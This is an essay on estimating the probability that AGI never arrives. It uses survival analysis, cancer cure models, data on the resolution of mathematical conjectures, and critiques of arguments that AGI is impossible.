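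A forecaster's estimate of the yearly chance of AGI can fall because the real chance is falling or because the forecaster is learning that it was low all along. The two explanations can produce the same forecasts.

Suppose one forecaster thinks that AGI has a constant hazard k but doesn't know its size, and gives k the prior density 300·exp(−300k), which has a mean of 1/300. Averaging the survival curves over k gives

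S(t) = ∫₀^∞ 300·exp(−300k) × exp(−kt) dk = 300/(300 + t).

A second forecaster thinks that the real hazard is 1/(300 + t), because each year uses up some of the best ideas. The survival function is again 300/(300 + t). Both forecasters therefore give the same probability that AGI will arrive by any given date, so neither its arrival date nor its continued absence can show which of them is right.

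Watching many objects doesn't necessarily help. Ord points out that if the objects in a population have different constant hazards, those with high hazards fail early and leave the more durable ones behind. The hazard of the surviving population then falls even though no object's hazard has changed.

Repeating the process under the same conditions does help. Physicists can watch many atoms of a single isotope, and if the same share of the remaining atoms decays every hour, the chance for each atom is constant. Nobody can rerun AI research from 1956, so the alternative is evidence about the research itself, such as whether new improvements take more resources than old ones, whether people are leaving the field, or how fast the systems are improving. The measurements of AI progress described earlier are evidence of this kind, and they suggest that the real chance has been rising while the estimate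 from failure alone was falling.

The two forecasters have different reasons for extending their curves. The first has assumed a fixed rate above zero, under which AGI is certain to arrive. The second has described a process that could change. If good ideas start to run out faster, the total hazard may be finite, and if a new method makes more of them available, the hazard may rise.

### Why doctors can see a plateau

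Cancer researchers can often estimate what share of patients will never relapse, even though they can't tell which ones. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the survival function. At each relapse, they multiply the previous survival estimate by the share of patients still under observation who did not relapse then. This gives the product (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)… from the discrete test, with each hazard estimated from the patients. If the curve levels off above zero, the height of the plateau estimates the share who are cured.

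The plateau appears only if researchers wait long enough. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues illustrate this in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) with a leukaemia trial that followed patients for up to 7.3 years and counted death, relapse or failed treatment as an event. The survival curve is flat at the end, with no events for more than a year. When they cut the data off after one year, the curve is still dropping. They also describe a study of six cancer trials, each analysed at two dates. In that study, early estimates of mean survival from cure models could differ meaningfully from later ones, in no predictable direction.

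*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) notes that patients who are not cured may relapse after the study ends, so even a long plateau can mislead. In the early 1990s the statisticians Ross Maller and Xian Zhou stated the condition that rules this out. They called it sufficient follow-up, and it requires the longest possible follow-up to be at least as long as the longest time an uncured patient could go without relapsing. *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* (2018) describes the condition as necessary and sufficient for the estimated share of cured patients to approach the true share as the number of patients grows. Without it, some of the patients on the plateau will relapse later, and the estimate is too high.

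Maller and Zhou also proposed a test. Suppose a study has 100 patients, the last relapse came in year 5, and the longest follow-up is seven years. The gap is two years, so the test counts the relapses in the last two years up to and including the final one. If there were three, it calculates

(1 − 3/100)^100 ≈ 4.8%.

A result below 5% counts as evidence of sufficient follow-up, because if relapses were still happening at that pace, a two-year gap would be surprising. (Later work found that the test reaches this verdict too often.)

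None of this works for a single case in which the event hasn't happened. The Kaplan–Meier curve for AGI has been at 100% since 1956, but it would also have been at 100% after one year, so reading it as a plateau repeats the mistake of setting the hazard to the share of past successes. The test can't be used either, because there is no last arrival of AGI from which to measure a gap.

Yuen and Musta (2024) point out in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* that real studies hardly ever meet the strict condition, since some cancers can return after 10 or 20 years. They would call follow-up sufficient if, for example, less than 1% of the uncured patients would relapse after the study. Under the 1/300 prior, the chance of no AGI falls to 1% only after about 29,600 years, so a 70-year record is far too short by that standard.

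The test also requires the user to choose a time by which a relapse would be almost impossible. Doctors can base this choice on biology and on the histories of earlier patients. In the leukaemia example, they typically consider someone cured after five years. Choosing such a date for AGI would assume much of what the record of failure was supposed to show.

### Open problems in mathematics

Other difficult goals could perhaps serve the same purpose as the other patients. The best data are on mathematical conjectures, which have a date of proposal and, if someone proves or disproves them, a date of resolution.

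*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) covers 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 resolved and 84 open. A constant chance of being resolved of about 1% a year fitted most of them. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, fits a similar list with a half-life of 117 years. Davidson's figure of 1 in 170 a year comes from this half-life.

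Neither study can show whether some conjectures will stay open forever. Hisano and Sornette also tried three other distributions but had too little data to choose among them. With their fitted values, the constant rate of 1% a year leaves one conjecture in 22,000 open after a thousand years, while the Burr distribution, one of the alternatives, leaves 9% open. All four distributions assume that every conjecture is eventually resolved. Bergal's Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero at 750 years, but only because the longest-lasting conjecture in the sample was resolved, which is little evidence about conjectures in general.

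Selection distorts both lists in opposite directions. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures resolved within a few years or decades are missing from theirs, because a problem usually becomes famous by resisting attack. This would make conjectures look harder than they are. Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone resolved it, which would leave out the unresolved conjectures that would reveal a plateau. An earlier estimate in *New Scientist* used a sample of 18 problems that had all been solved, so it could not have included a conjecture that stays open forever. It put the chance of solving P versus NP, a central question about the limits of computation, by 2024 at 50%. Hisano and Sornette put it at 41%, and the problem is still open.

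AI sharply raised the rate of solutions in 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that mathematicians had solved one by the start of 2026 and, with the help of AI, announced solutions to two more during the year. The rate before 2026, one solution in about 160 problem-years, is close to Bergal's. If both new solutions count, mathematicians solved two of the remaining six problems in a single year, about fifty times the earlier rate.

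The numbers are small, but a much larger sample supports the same conclusion. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and released results on 372 of them in October. OpenAI counts 63% of these, about 234, as full solutions. At the historical rates, 24 to 40 of 4,000 problems would be solved in a year. Complete computer-checked proofs accompany 42% of the results, and OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days.

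Samples with a known number of attempts are essential here, because, as Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, observe, companies announce successes and not failures. Several of the samples come from the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind:

| Problems attempted in 2026 | Number attempted | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Open Erdős problems, Google DeepMind's agent | 353 | 9 (2.5%) |
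| Conjectures about integer sequences, same agent | 492 | 44 (8.9%) |
| Especially hard and interesting Erdős problems, best of five models | 68 | 2 (3%) |
| OpenAI's October release | about 4,000 | about 234 in full, by OpenAI's count (5.9%) |

The first two rows come from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026). They show the share of problems resolved in one round of attempts, not yearly rates, and the problems differ in difficulty. A problem can also be listed as open after it has been solved. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that when a team led by Google DeepMind examined 700 supposedly open Erdős problems, it solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

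The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, is the most instructive case of a record of failure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) notes that it was resolved on 20 November 2026, after 167 years. Someone who saw a plateau in progress on the oldest conjectures in 2025 would have mistaken the limits of existing methods for a property of the problems.

One patient's relapse doesn't normally cause another's, but a single new method can resolve hundreds of conjectures at once. A hundred conjectures that stay open for a century because they all need the same missing tool are therefore much weaker evidence that an event will never occur than a hundred patients who don't relapse.

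Disproving a conjecture also resolves it. Of the 372 results in OpenAI's release, 21% were counterexamples. Similarly, a proof that a technology was impossible would resolve the question of whether it could be built, but the technology would never arrive. So even if every conjecture had been resolved, that wouldn't show that every technological goal is achievable.

### Comparable technologies

Technologies resemble AGI more closely, but the samples are worse. Davidson's 11 ambitious goals were all achieved. His reviewers suggested a list of ancient ambitions that included immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Of these, only flying to the moon has been achieved. The success rates differ so much mainly because the first list consists of achievements and the second of famously difficult dreams.

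A better sample would list what people were trying to build at some date, before anyone knew the outcomes, and then follow every item. One of Davidson's comparison classes, the technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020, comes close. He supposes that ten of them are transformative and expects fewer than one in twenty of those ten to arrive within ten years. But he uses this class only to check that his method doesn't predict too many breakthroughs, and six years is too short a follow-up to tell the impossible goals from the slow ones.

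Suppose that someone did have such a sample, with follow-up long enough to show that 30% of comparable goals are never achieved. A forecaster could then start with 30% on AGI never arriving and use the 1/300 prior for the rest. After 70 years of failure, the probability of never would be

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.81) ≈ 35%.

Only five of the 35 percentage points would come from AGI's own record, and the rest would come from the other technologies. The forecaster would still have to judge whether AGI resembles the goals that people never reached or the ones they reached only after a long time.

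## Is it credible that AGI can never be built?

Some critics of AI think there is a special reason why AGI will never arrive, whatever happened to comparable technologies. But people use "AGI is impossible" for three different claims, with different consequences for the hazard:

- **AGI is impossible in principle.** No computer program could do what the definition requires. The hazard is then exactly zero in every year, however hard people try.
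- **AGI is possible but out of reach.** A suitable program exists, but finding it would take more effort than people can ever spend. If success requires a minimum effort beyond that limit, the hazard is zero for good. If every attempt has a minute chance, the hazard is positive but negligible.
- **Current methods cannot produce AGI.** Those methods then contribute nothing to the hazard, but other methods still might, so the hazard is zero for good only if nobody ever finds one that works.

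Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the arguments against language models by the limit they invoke. Surprisingly many amount to the claim that such a model could not learn human-level language from a feasible amount of data. Even if that is right, it counts against only one method of building AGI and doesn't make the hazard permanently zero.

### Gödel's theorem

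The best-known argument that AGI is impossible in principle comes from the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, who later developed his own version. It relies on a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel about formal systems, which consist of axioms and mechanical rules of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, any consistent formal system that can do a certain amount of arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor disprove. One of them, the system's Gödel sentence, amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence", and it is true if the system is consistent.

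Lucas held that every machine is an instance of a formal system. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out Penrose's version in steps:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning.
2. The mathematician knows that her reasoning is sound, so F is sound. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
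4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence. She knows something that F′ cannot prove, so F did not capture her reasoning after all.

The weak point is step 2, because people make mistakes and can't be sure that their reasoning is sound. The encyclopedia article *Penrose–Lucas argument* attributes this objection to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Alan Turing had already made the matching point about machines. He wrote that the argument needs a machine that never errs, but that "this is not a requirement for intelligence" (quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines*, 2009).

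People also have blind spots of the kind Gödel found. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* covers an objection based on the Whiteley sentence, "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can assert it without contradiction, but that doesn't make them cleverer than Lucas. Koellner notes that Gödel himself did not argue that his theorems rule out a mechanical mind.

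A recent reply concerns Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that a consistent system cannot prove the sentence expressing its own consistency. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) argues that this sentence is stronger than consistency requires, and that the standard axioms of arithmetic can verify their own consistency by another kind of proof. The system still can't prove its Gödel sentence, so this reply answers only part of the argument.

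Current AI systems don't settle whether Penrose is right about Gödel sentences, but they show that the answer may matter little for AGI. They make errors, yet people used them to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. If human mathematicians have an insight that no program can share, the hardest mathematics of 2026 did not require it. Penrose also suspects that the brain relies on a process that no ordinary computer can carry out, but even if he is right, a machine built to use the same process might still match the brain.

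### Complex systems

The human brain is the obvious reply to the claim that AGI is impossible. It is a physical object with human-level intelligence, and it evolved without anyone understanding how it works. If a computer can simulate any physical object, it can simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject this reply, although they too think the mind is wholly physical. They argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that mathematics can only partially model a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states. They count the human brain and its environment as such systems, and conclude that no program will ever reproduce human intelligence.

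They have three objections to simulating a brain. First, the principle that a computer can simulate any finite physical system is a conjecture. Second, a simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can obtain. Third, even a perfect simulation would follow only one of the courses a brain might take, and it would not predict the open world around the brain.

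The first two objections are reasonable doubts about copying a brain particle by particle. The third concerns something AGI doesn't need. A simulated engineer would not have to predict the world perfectly, or even predict what the original engineer would do, as long as she was equally good at engineering. AGI also doesn't require copying a brain, just as chess programs beat every human player without a model of any player's brain.

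Landgrebe and Smith's more formal argument concerns non-ergodic processes, in which the average over time in one history can differ from the average over all possible histories. In an example they borrow from the physicist Ole Peters, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the mean wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while the median is half a percent of it.

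Landgrebe and Smith point out that machine learning guarantees good performance only if new situations come from the same distribution as the training data. In a world that isn't ergodic, the distribution keeps changing, so the guarantee fails. But a system can do well without a guarantee. People also learn from a limited past and then cope with a changing world, so Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason why brains can do this and computers cannot. Non-ergodicity is not enough, since a computer can exactly model the gamble, which is also non-ergodic. They reply that such simple examples don't generalise to real complex systems, but that is the claim they have to establish.

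Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. When OpenAI audited 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed, it found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions from memory. Memorised solutions inflate models' scores, but some of the flawed tests lowered scores by rejecting correct answers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks do not show that AGI is impossible.

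Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that, on constantly renewed tests, machines will fail at material absent from their training data. AI solutions to previously unsolved mathematics problems in 2026 count heavily against this, because those solutions could not have been in the training data. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics is closed and orderly, unlike a conversation or a business. There is less evidence about long, open-ended work, so their argument is harder to rule out there.

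### The intractability proof

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that a computer could think like a person, but deny that anyone can find the right program in a realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them, and can use any learning method, present or future. Her task is to find a program, no longer than some limit, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than random choice would. She doesn't have to succeed every time.

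They prove that this task is intractable, meaning that the resources it needs grow astronomically as situations become more complex. The proof links it to a problem already known to be intractable. In that problem, someone receives samples of data and must decide whether a short program predicts the data perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than chance, given a promise that one of the two is true. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, anyone could run it on the samples and check whether the resulting program beat chance. That would solve the other problem quickly too, so she can't have one.

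Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and call such systems "decoys". Van Rooij went further in a 2026 Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that training can never bring AI to human-level cognition, even with astronomical resources.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The proof requires a method that works on any data a computer can generate quickly, but Dr. Ingenia needs only one that works on human behaviour. Human behaviour is highly structured; people playing chess, for instance, follow the rules. The proof shows that every learning method fails on some data, but not that they all fail on human behaviour. The same reasoning would imply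 that no program can learn to tell dark images from bright ones, or to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which programs learned to do years ago.

Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is feasible. A repaired proof that AGI is infeasible would need to define human-like behaviour precisely and allow for learning methods that suit the structure of the data, as some neural networks suit images.

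Experience with chatbots supports the objection. Dr. Ingenia's program only has to beat random choice slightly. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible answer to a question, but today's chatbots usually give sensible answers. This suggests that the theorem is a poor guide to learning from real human data, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what happens as situations grow without limit. AGI also doesn't have to behave like a human, since a program that did every job well in an inhuman way would meet Davidson's definition.

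Even if the proof did apply to human behaviour, the hazard would still be above zero, so the proof would support the claim that AGI is out of reach but not that it is impossible in principle. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that a suitable program exists. Suppose it is a million bits long and somebody tries random programs of that length forever, one per second. Each try has the same tiny chance of success, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually, but the average wait is more than 10^301,000 years.

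Evolution produced human-level intelligence, which is evidence that AGI is not out of reach. Guerzhoy argues that if producing such intelligence is intractable, then either P equals NP, so that many problems that look intractable are not, or life on Earth was exponentially lucky. Such luck is possible, because only creatures on a lucky planet would be around to ask the question. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the standard view that P and NP differ. Producing one brain of fixed size may also have been feasible even if the general problem is intractable.

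Davidson uses the example of evolution to make a forecast. His log-uniform model puts 80% of its probability on a range of twenty factors of ten, from roughly the computation needed to run and debug a program on the scale of a human brain to the computation that evolution used. The reason is that if evolution found intelligence by blind trial and error, engineers with as much computation should have a good chance of finding it too, unless evolution was very lucky.

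### How much probability zero deserves

None of these arguments makes it likely that AGI is impossible in principle, but a forecaster who rejects them all may still keep a small probability on a hazard of exactly zero. Someone who is 98% sure that every argument for impossibility fails still gives a 2% chance that one is sound, and there may also be a sound argument that nobody has thought of. As shown earlier, a forecaster who starts with no probability on a hazard of zero will never assign it any, however many attempts fail.

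Davidson thinks AGI is feasible in principle. He set his initial weights of 10% to 20% on "impossible" by intuition, and they also cover the view that AGI is merely very hard. He thinks it is reasonable to give that view some weight but unreasonable to be confident in it. The weight on a hazard rate of exactly zero must therefore be smaller than his total for "impossible".

Progress since then should further lower the probability that AGI is impossible, but how much depends on why someone thinks it might be. If a forecaster starts at 10% and judges today's AI systems to be five times as likely if AGI is possible as if it is not, the probability of impossibility falls to about 2%. But someone who always expected machines to master mathematics and programming and then get stuck on practical judgement has seen little reason to change their mind.

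For practical forecasts, the difference between zero and a tiny positive rate hardly matters:

| Yearly chance of AGI | AGI within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Within a million years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0 |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 0.1% | 63% | 0 |

If a forecaster moves a 10% weight from a rate of exactly zero to one in a million a year, the overall chance of AGI within a century rises by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but the probability that AGI never arrives falls by 10 percentage points. We could not distinguish the two rates from any feasible record, since it would take 2.3 million years of failure to favour zero by ten to one. The zeros in the last column assume that the attempt never ends. If natural disasters ended it at the rate of 1 in 870,000 a year used earlier,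 a one-in-a-million annual chance of AGI would still leave a 53% probability that AGI never arrives.

A forecaster can therefore treat "impossible" and "almost impossible" alike for any plan or bet, and distinguish them only when someone asks about "never" in the strict sense.

### When the definition decides

Whether AGI ever arrives also depends on what counts as AGI. Some people already apply the term to current systems. Davidson's definition is stricter and includes a condition on cost. If programs could do every job but always cost slightly more than human workers, AGI in his sense would never arrive, although many people would say it had.

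Landgrebe and Smith set a different kind of standard, defining intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". On a strict reading, a system that learned from data has had preparation, so it fails however well it performs. People have had years of preparation too, so the definition would also exclude them unless it treated their learning differently from a machine's.

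Requiring AGI to learn everything doesn't avoid the problem either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies a known result that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible task, so a method that does better on some tasks must do worse on others. No machine or person can be general in that sense. A usable definition has to specify which tasks count, and people who choose different tasks can disagree about whether the same machine is AGI.

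This ambiguity can add to a forecaster's probability of never. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI in Davidson's sense a 5% chance of never arriving, but sees a 20% chance that whoever judges the matter will use a standard that no machine can meet. The probability that the judge never announces AGI is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%.

Most of the 24% concerns the judge and not the technology.

People may also raise the standard for AGI whenever a machine meets it, so that "AGI" always means something machines can't yet do. The hazard would then be zero every year, and we could learn nothing about what machines can do from a long record of failure. Guerzhoy expects any demonstration of a human-level language system to come before a formal proof that it is human-level. So people could use AGI every day while still disputing whether it had arrived. A forecast of "never" is informative only if the forecaster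 fixes the tasks, the level of performance and the cost in advance.
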